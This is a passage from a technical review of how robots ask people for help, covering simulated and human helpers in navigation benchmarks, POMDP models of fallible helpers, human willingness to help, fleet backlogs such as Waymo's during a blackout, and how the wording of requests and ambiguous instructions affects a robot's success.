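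The 53 percent applies to descriptions that some robots receive at the start, not to the helper's answers, and AIUTA didn't use these descriptions in its original tests. Zorzi and colleagues attribute them to LLaVA 1.6, the same small model that answered for the user, and conclude that the quality of the answers was limited too. Taioli and colleagues, however, say the descriptions in the dataset they built on came from a pipeline with different models. Nobody counted how many of the helper's answers were wrong, but the descriptions show that models of that generation often got the details of an object wrong, and CoIN's robot asks about such details.

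QAsk-Nav replaced the helper with a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B. AIUTA's success on familiar kinds of object rose from 7.42 to 10.46 percent, which the researchers credit to the better descriptions. But the 7.42 percent comes from the original CoIN test, where the robot was at first told only the kind of object and the small model answered its questions. The richer instructions, the better helper or both could explain the improvement.

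A wrong answer can also affect later tasks. The robot in *Ask to Evolve* stores its conversations together with the places they refer to. When it repeated the 100 route-following tasks with these memories and no helper, it again succeeded every time and took shorter routes. It would store a mistaken answer in the same memory. The robot can correct a record when it sees something that contradicts it, but the experiment did not test this with an unreliable helper.

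*Ask When It Pays* includes one deliberate mistake, a hint given with each task that imitates someone's imperfect memory of where the target is. The hint points to another object of the same kind in the same room or, if there is none, to the nearest one elsewhere. This is more like a human mistake than the random errors in *Just Ask*, because someone who remembers a laptop in the study may well be thinking of the wrong laptop. The main results don't separate the effect of the hint, so they don't show how well the robot copes with it.

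### The case for speed and repeatability

The researchers who built these benchmarks know that a model is not a person, but Taioli and colleagues argue that human replies vary too much, cost too much and take too long for large tests. Their benchmark has 1,649 tasks, and nobody can write the answers in advance because the robot may ask about anything in view.

Zorzi and colleagues found that people took between 4 and 15 seconds to reply, while a model took as little as 2. Their test of question-asking has about 400 episodes, with an average of more than four candidate objects in each, and the best robot model asks about one question per candidate, or roughly 1,600 questions in total. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost four and a half hours to answer them, and would have to do it again for every new robot. A model replying in two seconds would need less than an hour and could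 run many episodes at once.

A fast helper also makes it possible to collect training data. The team trained Light-CoNav, a small model that can run on a robot, on 28,000 examples. For about 4,000 of them, one copy of Gemini 3 Flash asked questions and another copy answered. *RMM* had already identified this set-up as a limitation, because copies of the same model can share misunderstandings.

Testing questions separately from navigation also reveals mistakes that don't show up in a success rate. In this test, the robot sees a series of objects that differ from the target in a few details, such as the colour of a sofa. For each object, the robot can ask a question or decide whether the object is the target.

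| Robot's model | Correct decisions (%) | Questions per object |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 0.96 |
| Light-CoNav | 45 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 32 | 0.12 |
| AIUTA | 30 | 1.15 |

When the robot started with just a word such as "bed", Light-CoNav made only 6 percent of its decisions correctly. It tended to guess when it needed to ask. Even a perfect helper can't prevent this kind of failure, because the robot doesn't ask for help.

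### Comparisons with human helpers

Both teams checked whether robots do as well with people as with models. For CoIN, 20 volunteers each helped with two tasks, answering the robot through a chat window. The researchers tested the model on the same 40 tasks.

| Who answered | Success (%) | Success weighted by path length (%) | Questions per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 42.50 | 15.48 | 1.10 |
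| People | 42.50 | 17.44 | 1.29 |

The robot succeeded in 17 of the 40 tasks with each kind of helper, and Taioli and colleagues report no statistical difference. They conclude that the simulated helper is reliable for evaluation. The success rates are higher than in the main test because they chose only tasks in which the robot could detect the target.

Forty tasks are too few to detect a moderate difference, because each success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The robot also asked only slightly more than one question per successful task, so the helper had few chances to affect the result. Suppose people gave a wrong answer one time in ten, and each wrong answer ruined a task that would otherwise have succeeded. The robot would lose about two of its 17 successes, or 5 percentage points, and the test would probably not detect that drop.

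For QAsk-Nav, Zorzi and colleagues had people answer questions from Gemini 3 Flash and report results similar to those with model answers at all six levels of detail in the robot's starting description. At the most detailed level, the robot made 96 percent of its decisions correctly when models answered and 94 percent when people did. Answers matter least at this level, because the robot already has the target's colour, surroundings and a distinctive feature. The caption of their table mentions Light-CoNav in connection with the human test, but Light-CoNav scored only 68 percent at the most detailed level, so the 94 percent is almost certainly Gemini's.

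The two studies support the limited claim that a robot does about equally well with help from a person or a model when both look at the same picture and answer the same kind of question. This is useful to know because a model might have used words that suit other models but not people, and the small shared model in CoIN made that a real possibility.

### What a picture on the screen leaves out

CoIN's volunteers could see the target's picture throughout the task. Taioli and colleagues intended this to represent someone who has the object in mind. They also encouraged the volunteers to answer truthfully. All 20 volunteers had a background in engineering, computer science or a related field. QAsk-Nav's annotators saw the picture directly above the box where they typed their answers.

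People at home have to rely on memory. Someone who wants a particular picture from the hallway may remember that it shows a boat, but not whether the frame is black or dark brown, which is the kind of detail CoIN's robot looks for. The volunteer can check the frame when the picture is on the screen, but might otherwise guess, and a wrong answer could lead the robot to reject the right picture.

The picture can also change what the robot asks. In Zorzi and colleagues' example of their annotation tool, the robot asks whether "the target image" includes a green banker's lamp and small potted plants. That question makes sense only to someone who has an image of the target. A person who asked for a book rack would first have to work out which image the robot meant.

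The comparisons therefore test whether people and models express the same visible facts in ways that the robot can use, not whether people remember the facts, know them in the first place or are willing to stop and answer. People's reply times of 4 to 15 seconds also come from annotators who were sitting at a screen to answer questions, so they are a poor guide to how long a robot would wait in a busy kitchen.

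*Ask to Evolve* doesn't compare human and simulated helpers, but its robot got help from people in a real building. Over two days, it completed three trips along an office floor, the longest about 87 metres. It asked for directions near a glass office, and later had someone open a door that had been open when it set out. Three successful trips can't establish how often people would help. None of the simulated helpers in these four projects can open a door, since they can only answer in words.

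A small change to the existing studies would test memory. The researchers could show volunteers the picture for a minute, take it away, and start the robot an hour later. They could also let volunteers answer "I don't remember", which would show whether the robot can continue without the detail it asked for.

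## Whether helpers are present, willing and right

CoIN's volunteers had agreed to sit at a screen and answer a robot's questions. A robot in an office corridor has to find someone and persuade them to stop, and that person may not know the answer. Researchers worked on these problems years before VNLA, starting from a planning model that did not include them.

### An oracle at a fixed price

*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) describes a robot that can find out where it is only by asking. In this POMDP, the robot gets no observations from the world. At each step, it either acts or consults an oracle, which incurs a fixed penalty. The oracle is available everywhere and reveals the robot's exact state. The model is the same whether the oracle is a person or a very accurate sensor.

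Suppose a robot is 75 percent sure which of two doors is the right one. The right door earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. If the robot guesses, it can expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. With the oracle's answer it always gets 10, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 5 points.

The calculation is harder in a longer task, because each answer affects how uncertain the robot will be later. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso estimate the value of asking from the solution to an easier problem, in which the robot always knows its state. Their 2008 paper, *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs*, extends the method to look further ahead. Separating questions from actions let them solve a problem with hundreds of thousands of combinations of state and action, so assuming a perfect helper simplified the mathematics as well as the robot's job.

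### A response rate and an accuracy for each person

Veloso then worked with Rosenthal and Dey on the Human Observation Provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP), a model with people in place of the oracle. The robot can ask each person only at their own office. Each person has their own response rate (α), accuracy (η) and penalty for being asked, which applies only if they answer. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action other than asking.

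In the two-door example, suppose the robot loses 1 point for each answer it receives, and the person answers 70 percent of requests, with 90 percent of the answers correct. Following an answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7 points on average. If the person doesn't answer, the robot guesses and expects 5 points. Asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 points on average, compared with 9 for asking an oracle with the same 1-point deduction. If only 80 percent of the answers are correct, following one is worth 5 points, the same as guessing, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

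In this example, a low response rate reduces the benefit of asking but can't make asking harmful, because an unanswered request carries no penalty. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that such a request hasn't bothered anyone, and they note that this lets the robot take more chances on people who may be out. In a real office, the robot loses time while it waits, and a knock on the door can interrupt someone who ignores it.

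### Learning about helpers without another oracle

A robot that is new to a building doesn't know anyone's α or η. Earlier learning methods relied on an oracle to reveal the true state, which would defeat the purpose here. Rosenthal and colleagues' algorithm, LM-HOP, updates its estimates from the answers alone. After a request in run t, it changes the estimated response rate for each office:

if nobody answers: new α = (1 − b/t) × old α

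if someone answers: new α = (1 − b/t) × old α + b/t

Here b is the probability the robot assigns to being at that office. Suppose that in its tenth run the robot is 80 percent sure it is outside Ana's office and 20 percent sure it is outside Ben's, and both estimates are 0.5. If no one answers, Ana's estimate falls to 0.46 and Ben's to 0.49. If someone answers, they rise to 0.54 and 0.51.

The rule for accuracy is similar. If the answer is "Ben's office", Ben's estimated accuracy goes up and everyone else's goes down, in each case in proportion to b. Suppose the robot is outside Ben's office and Ben says so. If both estimates start at 0.5, Ben's rises by 0.01 and Ana's falls by 0.04, though Ana said nothing. The robot bases these estimates on its own beliefs, and it asks for help mainly when those beliefs are poor. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with response rates,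 where someone who is always in gets part of the blame for an absent neighbour.

Working out a new plan takes a lot of computation, so the robot does it only when a χ² test at 95 percent confidence shows that the replies differ significantly from those expected. If the expected answer rate is 70 percent and the robot has made 20 requests, ten unanswered requests would not quite trigger a new plan, but eleven would.

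The researchers tested LM-HOP on a small simulated problem with the same rewards and penalty as the two-door problem. The two simulated people had true response rates of 70 and 40 percent, and the algorithm estimated 67 and 41 percent. It took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to reach these estimates but recalculated its plan only 20 to 30 times. Earlier methods needed 1,000 to a million recalculations on problems of similar size.

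The rewards were less impressive, averaging 3.02 points over 10,000 runs while the robot was learning. A robot that never asks should average 5, as in the two-door example, and one that knew everyone's true figures from the start averaged 5.58. Much of the loss probably comes from the random actions the robot takes to gather information. As printed, the algorithm makes these actions more frequent as the runs go on. This is the reverse of usual practice and may be a misprint.

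For a more realistic case, Rosenthal and colleagues used data on who was in at 78 offices in their own building. They modelled a part of the building with 37 offices and had the robot plan a trip to a laboratory. The robot chose a longer route over the shortest one because more of the people along it were likely to be in. They expected this to make more trips succeed, but they compared only the routes.

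### Finding someone to press the lift button

The robot in that building was CoBot, which has wheels but no arms. However certain it becomes, it needs someone to open doors, press lift buttons or pour coffee. One solution is for it to stay close to a person who needs it. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010), CoBot guides a visitor to a series of meetings. The visitor doesn't know the way but can read a door label when the robot is lost, and has a reason to help because a lost robot makes the visitor late.

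CoBot has no companion on a delivery and may find nobody at the lift. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people what the robot should do in that case. The survey had 100 questions, many with maps showing where the robot and its possible helpers were.

- **Where to look first.** In 60 percent of the answers about the lift and 80 percent of those about coffee, people said the robot should check for someone already there before going to an office. A person waiting for the lift has little extra to do.
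- **How far to walk.** Most people would go up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4 percent would come from anywhere in the building.
- **How often to ask.** People's willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked that week and how recently.
- **Wasted trips.** Asked to imagine helping at an empty lift, 69 percent were willing to help again within eight hours. If someone else had turned up at the lift in the meantime, only 47 percent were.

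CoBot therefore waits at the lift for a while and then goes to the office with the lowest expected cost. Rosenthal and Veloso split the response rate into α, the chance that the person is in, and w, the chance that they agree to help. They add e, the chance that the person can do the job, since not everyone can work the coffee machine. Leaving out the penalties for failed and unnecessary help, the cost of trying an office is

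travel + α × interruption + αw × walk back + (1 − αwe) × starting again

If someone is in 70 percent of the time, agrees 60 percent of the time and succeeds 95 percent of the time, αwe is 0.40, and the robot has to start again after three visits in five. The penalty for starting again depends on the same calculation for every remaining office. This takes too long in a large building, so CoBot uses a fixed penalty.

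The survey measures what people think they would do for a robot, and they may be less helpful in practice. Nanavati and colleagues cite work by Rosenthal in which 37 percent of office occupants noticed a robot asking for help and didn't interact with it.

### Separating helpfulness from busyness

Someone who ignores a robot three times may dislike helping robots or may have been busy each time. The robot should stop asking that person in the first case and try again later in the second, but it can't tell the two apart from a single response rate.

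To separate them, Nanavati and colleagues had 140 paid participants play an office worker in a simple online game. The participants went from room to room fixing computers, with tight deadlines, looser ones or none, while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Of its 1,260 requests, participants ignored 45.3 percent, declined 21.3 percent and led the robot to the right room for 29.3 percent. The remaining 4.1 percent were mistakes, such as agreeing to help and then immediately stopping. For KnowNo's kitchen robot, asking could be worthwhile only if at least 54 percent of requests got a correct result, far more than the 29 percent here, although leading a robot to a room takes longer than naming a bowl.

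The researchers fitted this formula to the data:

P(helps) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here h is the person's own helpfulness, which averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Busyness, b, is the time a person needs for their own task divided by the time they have, so it is 0 when there is no deadline, and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The table shows the formula's predictions for a typical person and for people one standard deviation less or more helpful.

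| Situation | Less helpful (%) | Typical (%) | More helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 8 | 49 | 92 |
| Just enough time to help; robot asks one time in five | 3 | 24 | 78 |
| Just enough time to help; robot asks every time | 1 | 11 | 58 |
| Barely enough time for own task; robot asks one time in five | under 1 | 7 | 46 |
| Barely enough time for own task; robot asks every time | under 1 | under 1 | 8 |

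The likelihood of helping varies at least as much between people as between situations. A helpful person on a tight deadline is about as likely to help as a typical person with nothing to do. Frequent requests reduce help only from busy people. With no deadline, ρ drops out of the formula, and in the data it had no significant effect on people with free time.

Nanavati and colleagues then tested whether a robot could use this. In a new study with 100 participants, the robot met each person 20 times in each of two games and decided each time whether to ask. It earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request. Without help, it picked one of 31 rooms at random.

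| What the robot models | Requests | Requests that brought help | Right rooms | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person and the situation | 7.76 | 3.83 | 4.29 | 2.74 |
| The situation only | 9.64 | 3.26 | 3.80 | 1.87 |
| The person only | 10.40 | 3.48 | 3.88 | 1.80 |

With the full model, the robot gets help on 49 percent of its requests, compared with about a third with the others. Most of the benefit goes to the people, who face fewer badly timed interruptions. The robot also reaches slightly more rooms, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

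A robot that learns who is helpful will also keep going back to the same people. Nanavati and colleagues point to evidence that women are more helpful, or that others expect them to be, so such a robot could add to an unequal burden on women. They suggest penalizing the robot for asking the same person repeatedly. Some participants objected to the robot's reliance on them. One wrote that it should ask the employees responsible for it, and others expected it to learn from their help, which it never did.

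The robot in this study updates its estimate of a person slowly, because the researchers knew that their model mispredicted 22 percent of responses. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) updates much faster. In one session, a person refused two requests in a row, and the robot's estimate of the chance of help fell to 5 percent. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 percent. The person's willingness seems to have depended on the robot giving a reason, which neither a fixed response rate nor the formula above accounts for.

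### Passers-by on a university campus

People in the street have less reason to stop for a robot than office workers, who see the same one every week and may benefit from its deliveries. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put a robot that looked like a delivery robot on a campus in Sydney for 15.5 hours. It drove up to a puddle with leaves in it and stopped, as if unsure whether it could go on. A pair of lenses on its body then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help, and could reply by speaking.

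One researcher drove the robot with a gamepad, while another listened to what people said and chose the text on its screen. The robot's uncertainty was also staged, since the puddle was always safe to cross.

Passers-by helped the robot 29 times, 12 times alone and 17 times in groups. In 23 cases they told the robot what to do, usually with words like "it's safe to go". Four people cleared the path and two pushed the robot forward, so a helper may take over even when a robot asks for information. The researchers used samples of video to estimate how many people walked past, which gives a rough idea of how rare help was.

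| Place | Hours | People per minute | Times people helped | People passing for each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | 6.5 | 7.3 | 14 | About 200 |
| Main path to public transport | 5.5 | 28.2 | 10 | About 930 |
| Courtyard | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | About 210 |

These figures understate how helpful people were, because the robot spent part of each session driving back to its starting point. The comparison between places is still useful. The main path had about four times as many people per minute as the pavement but slightly fewer offers of help per hour, so a robot that looks for the busiest spot won't necessarily find help sooner.

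Much of the problem was how the robot asked for help. Yu and colleagues chose not to have it speak, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to help. When few people stopped, they added a waving flag and later a beep. The beep made more people look but didn't noticeably increase the number who helped. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and walked on, nine told the researchers they hadn't realized it needed anything. Some had mistaken the flag for a greeting or the beep for a warning to keep clear. Three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that the robot was in trouble but left it alone, most often because it was someone else's property, but also because they felt unqualified to help or worried about breaking it.

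A planner that recorded all 21 as "no answer" would mix people who never received the question with people who decided not to answer. A clearer request might reach the first group, but the people who thought it rude to touch the robot would need permission to do so.

### One operator for several robots

A company can avoid depending on passers-by by paying someone to help. To keep costs down, one operator usually has to cover several robots, and then a helper who is always at work can still be unavailable. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, have the robots bid for the operator's time. Each robot's bid is

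bid = expected reward if the operator acts − expected reward if the robot acts

The operator helps the robot with the highest bid, as long as that bid is above zero, and the others carry on alone. Suppose completing a task is worth 10 points. A robot with a 50 percent chance of success alone and 80 percent with the operator bids 3. A robot with chances of 20 and 60 percent bids 4 and gets the help, though the operator is less likely to succeed with that robot.

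The robots have to estimate the operator's skill. In one test, the operator's chance of success at some tasks was 0.1 + 0.9θ, where θ is an unknown skill between 0 and 1. Each time the operator helps, all the robots see the result and update a shared estimate of θ. A robot may therefore bid for help it hardly needs because the result gives the other robots information about the operator's skill. Costen and colleagues encourage this with a bonus for reducing the uncertainty about θ.

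They compared their method with an earlier one that assumes the operator's success rates are known and that the operator always does better than the robot. With four simulated robots crossing a city grid, the average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with the earlier method. Rewards are negative because every move carries a penalty. When they increased the number of robots from two to eight, the reward per robot fell with both methods because each robot got less of the operator's time.

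The operator in these tests is a program with a fixed skill. It doesn't get tired or need time to understand what a new robot is looking at. Hoque and colleagues' ten participants, who looked after three simulated arms while playing cards, were closer to a real operator, but they too dealt with only a few robots.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has remote staff who answer questions from its cars. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that a power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went out across a third of the city. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some blocking intersections.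 Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

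Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut triples the rate to 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait half an hour.

The formula for success with a fallible helper uses a single response rate, which assumes that each request has the same chance of an answer regardless of what the other robots are doing. In San Francisco, the same event made many cars unsure at once, so the chance of a prompt answer was lowest when the cars needed it most. A fleet could have an excellent average response rate over a year and still fail on a day like this. Delays can also cause more delays. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others.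 A remote assistant who deals with each car separately may then correctly answer a question from a car that still can't move because another is in its way.

Waymo told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. It then began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. A car with data showing that the whole district is dark has less reason to ask about each signal, so the update changes what prompts requests for help but leaves the helpers unchanged. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should go further and make a company whose cars mishandle a blackout prove that the cars can handle an earthquake.

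### A wrong answer about a school bus

In January 2026, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says the car had stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there were no crashes.

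The assistant wasn't the only source of such errors. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, and the company had issued a recall in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In this case, though, the car had done the right thing before it asked. Without an answer, the car might have held up traffic until the bus left, but waiting wouldn't have been illegal.

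One wrong answer can't tell us how accurate Waymo's assistants are. They could be right nearly every time, and a large fleet would still get some wrong answers. How much harm these do depends on whether the car treats an answer as a command or as evidence. Suppose a car is 90 percent sure that a bus has its signals on, and the assistant is right 95 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

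(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

Even with such a reliable assistant, there would be almost a one-in-three chance that children were getting on or off. Waiting is a minor inconvenience compared with that risk, so the car should stay where it is and ask someone to look again.

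## Ambiguity in the robot's question and in the person's answer

An oracle helper always takes a question as the robot meant it, and its reply always fits one of the options the robot is considering. A person who is present, willing and well informed may still hand over the wrong part because the robot described it badly. The robot may also misunderstand a good reply. Some questions have no settled answer. For example, a person who asks for "a few" blocks may never have thought about how many that would be.

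### How a robot can choose its words

Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied ambiguity in the robot's question in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*. Their robots assembled a small IKEA table by following a 48-step plan that takes about ten minutes without failures. In the experiments, failures occurred about every two minutes. When the state of the table doesn't match the plan, a program works out which human action would fix the problem, such as handing over a particular leg. The robot then has to put that action into words.

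A robot that follows spoken commands needs a model that goes from words to objects and actions. Inverse semantics uses the same model in the other direction. The robot starts with the action it wants and searches a small grammar for the sentence with the highest score. Call each way of matching a sentence's phrases to objects and actions a "reading", and let the fit of a reading be the model's probability that the words and the things correspond. Tellex and colleagues compared two scores:

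S1 = the best fit among readings that lead to the intended action

S2 = (total fit of readings that lead to the intended action) / (total fit of all readings)

S1 models only the scene, while S2 also models the listener by estimating how likely someone who reads the sentence is to do what the robot wants.

Suppose the robot needs a white table leg lying on a black table, and another white leg is on the floor. The table of fits for this example uses made-up values, with one interpretation for each leg.

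| Request | Fit, leg on the table | Fit, leg on the floor | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

S1 gives a higher score to the short request, which leaves the person to guess between two legs. Under S1, each added phrase multiplies the fit by a number no greater than 1, so a longer description can never score higher than the shorter one it extends. S2 gives a higher score to the long request because that request rules out the wrong leg.

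The listener inside S2 is another simulated person. Its knowledge of language comes mainly from 326 requests that online workers wrote to match videos of people assembling furniture. If the model misjudges how people understand a phrase, the robot can give a misleading request a high score.

### Tests of the requests with people

In an online test, people saw a picture of the scene with a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response.

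| Request | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21.0 |
| Template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0 |
| Chosen with S1 | 52.3 |
| Chosen with S2 | 64.3 |
| Written by the researchers | 94.0 |

Guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. Modelling the listener (S2) raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the researchers' own requests scored almost 30 points higher than S2, so most of S2's errors were due to wording. For example, many people confused the leg "near the black table" with the one under it, and the robot's grammar had no "next to".

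Tellex and colleagues also had 16 people do an assembly task of their own alongside the robots. The robots said only "Please help me" to half of them and used S2 with the other half. The robots made 102 requests and waited up to a minute each time.

| Measure | "Please help me" | S2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help given without errors (%) | 57.1 | 77.6 | 0.039 |
| Problem solved within a minute (%) | 70.3 | 80 | 0.174 |
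| Time to help, except when handing over parts (seconds) | 33.3 | 25.1 | 0.092 |

Only the difference in errors is statistically significant. The two groups solved a similar share of problems, probably because people who heard a vague request could try several things within the minute. In this setting, a vague request mainly wasted the person's effort. Some participants replied with questions, which the robots couldn't answer.

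The robots used one listener model for everybody, though people differ in what they know and can see. A later extension, *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans*, also lets a robot describe an object by where it used to be. This gives the robot more ways to single out the object, but it helps only a listener who saw it there.

### The same request with and without labels

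Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, measured how much a request's success depends on what the listener knows. They built a browser game called LD-HRI (Listener Differences in Human-Robot Interaction). One person, the speaker, plays the robot and writes a single request for help. Another person, the listener, reads the request and tries to carry it out.

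"Expert" listeners see reference information on the screen that "novices" don't. The labels refer only to this difference; novices rated their familiarity with robots slightly higher than experts did (3.36 versus 3.11 out of 5).

| Task | What only experts see from the start | Odds ratio in favour of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the robot to a hidden goal | A legend showing what each key does | 2.3 |
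| Connect two robot parts | The parts' names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin" | 12.9 |
| Find an object in a building | Room and object labels | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Find the robot's room, then connect two parts | Room and part names | 8.0 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the extra information made no difference. The advantage is smallest where novices can discover the missing information themselves. They can learn the keys by trying them, and a room's name appears when they enter it. But the names of the parts are invented, and novices can't find out by exploring which part is the Vornak. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the ratios don't show which kind of knowledge matters most.

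The 62 speakers wrote 446 requests, and 178 listeners made 1,302 attempts to follow them. Experts succeeded in 76.2 percent of their attempts and novices in 47.9 percent. This 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the information, because the two groups didn't receive the same mix of requests. On the 321 requests that reached both groups, experts succeeded in 76.9 percent of attempts and novices in 60.1 percent, a gap of about 17 points. Most checks that account for repeated attempts by the same people support an advantage for experts, but the difference in listeners' overall success rates was not significant (p = 0.076).

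The task of connecting two parts shows most clearly how wording affects the result.

| What the request contains | Requests | Experts' success (%) | Novices' success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 19 | 88.9 | 7.3 |
| Names and visible features, such as colour or shape | 43 | 93.6 | 57.9 |
| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7 | 68.8 |

The speakers knew that a listener might not see the names, yet some still relied on names alone. Adding a description didn't appear to make requests harder for experts, so a robot that doesn't know who is listening should probably give both the name and a description. This evidence is only a correlation, though, and speakers who described the parts may also have written better requests in other ways.

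Listeners could not ask the speaker anything. Ekpo and colleagues chose this rule because follow-up questions could hide the faults of a bad request. The success rates therefore measure how well the first message worked on its own, and they probably understate how well novices would do in a conversation. Someone who reads "connect the Vornak to the Torvin" would naturally ask which parts those are. But asking helps only if the robot can answer, and the furniture robots couldn't.

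### Requests written by language models

Ekpo and colleagues then had three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each write one request for each of eight scenes. Seventy people made 560 attempts to follow these 24 requests. Experts succeeded in 73.9 percent of their attempts and novices in 57.5 percent. In all four tasks, novices succeeded more often with the models' requests than with people's requests in the earlier study, by about 5 to 17 percentage points.

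This doesn't establish that the models write clearer requests. The researchers collected the two sets of results separately, with different samples of people. Some of the later participants may have played before, and parts of the game may have changed in the meantime. Each model wrote only one request per scene, so one lucky or unlucky phrase affected about 23 attempts.

The result depends on the choice of baseline. The novices' 57.5 percent is 9.6 points above their rate across all attempts with human-written requests, but 2.6 points below their rate for the 321 requests that both groups received. A fair test would randomly assign people in a single study to human-written or model-written requests for the same scenes.

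Novices are about 16 or 17 points behind experts with both kinds of request. The models wrote one request for both groups, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models could adapt their requests if told that the listener was a novice.

Ekpo and colleagues also adapted S1 and S2 to choose one human-written request for each of the eight scenes. The requests chosen with S1 had a success rate of 87.5 percent with experts and 25 percent with novices. Their version of S2 predicts a listener's success without information about whether the listener is an expert or a novice, and the requests chosen with it had a success rate of 62.5 percent with each group. With eight scenes, each scene counts for 12.5 percentage points, so neither method is clearly better. The trade-off is still plausible, because a model that averages people who know the part names with people who don't may describe neither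 group well.

### Who decides what "a few blocks" means

Even a clear question may have no definite answer. In KnowNo's simulated tests, the program that makes instructions vague may replace "two" or "three" blocks with "a few", "a couple of", "some" or "a handful of". Only the original number counts as correct, so a robot that moves two blocks fails if the original number was three. Similarly, for the instruction "next to the green bowl", only one side of the bowl counts as correct.

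Real people may not have a number or a side in mind. Someone who asks for a few blocks might accept two or three, and decide only when the robot asks. The questions KnowNo's robot asked about vague quantities were useful because the program used a fixed number, but many of them would needlessly interrupt a person who would accept either number.

In the kitchen tests, Ren and colleagues decided case by case whether the person had a preference. For "Bring me a cola", either Coke or Pepsi counts as correct. For "Put the Coke in the drawer", only one of the two drawers is correct. A real user could easily want a particular brand and accept either drawer.

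*The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) uses instructions written by people instead of a program. Fifty participants with no background in robotics watched videos of a robot doing 15 tasks. For each task, they worked out what the robot's user wanted and wrote how they would ask another person for it, which produced 750 instructions. But each video still shows a single goal defined by the researchers, so the videos can't show what else a user would have accepted.

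### Calibrating on people's disagreements

When people disagree about the right label, researchers usually keep the majority's choice. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can make prediction sets too small, and proposes keeping the share of people who chose each label instead.

Suppose ten people are asked how many blocks "a few" means. Six say three and four say two. The robot's model gives "three" a probability of 0.80 and "two" a probability of 0.15. If every calibration instruction is like this one and the label is always the majority's "three", every nonconformity score is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The robot then keeps only options with a probability of at least 0.80, so it moves three blocks without asking, which is wrong for four of the ten people.

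Stutz and colleagues instead draw several labels at random for each example, in proportion to how often people gave each answer. About four in ten labels are now "two", each with a score of 0.85. For a target of 90 percent, the threshold falls to 0.15 and both numbers stay in the set, so the robot asks.

They call this method Monte Carlo conformal prediction. If ε is the accepted failure rate, drawing one label per example gives the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − ε. Drawing several makes the result depend less on which labels happen to be drawn, but repeating an example breaks the assumption behind the usual proof. The guarantee then falls to 1 − 2ε, or 80 percent for a 90 percent target, although coverage in their tests stayed close to the target. Setting aside part of the calibration data for a correction raises the guarantee to almost 1 − ε. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*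 (2025) restores it fully by replacing the p-values in the proof with e-values, a different statistical measure.

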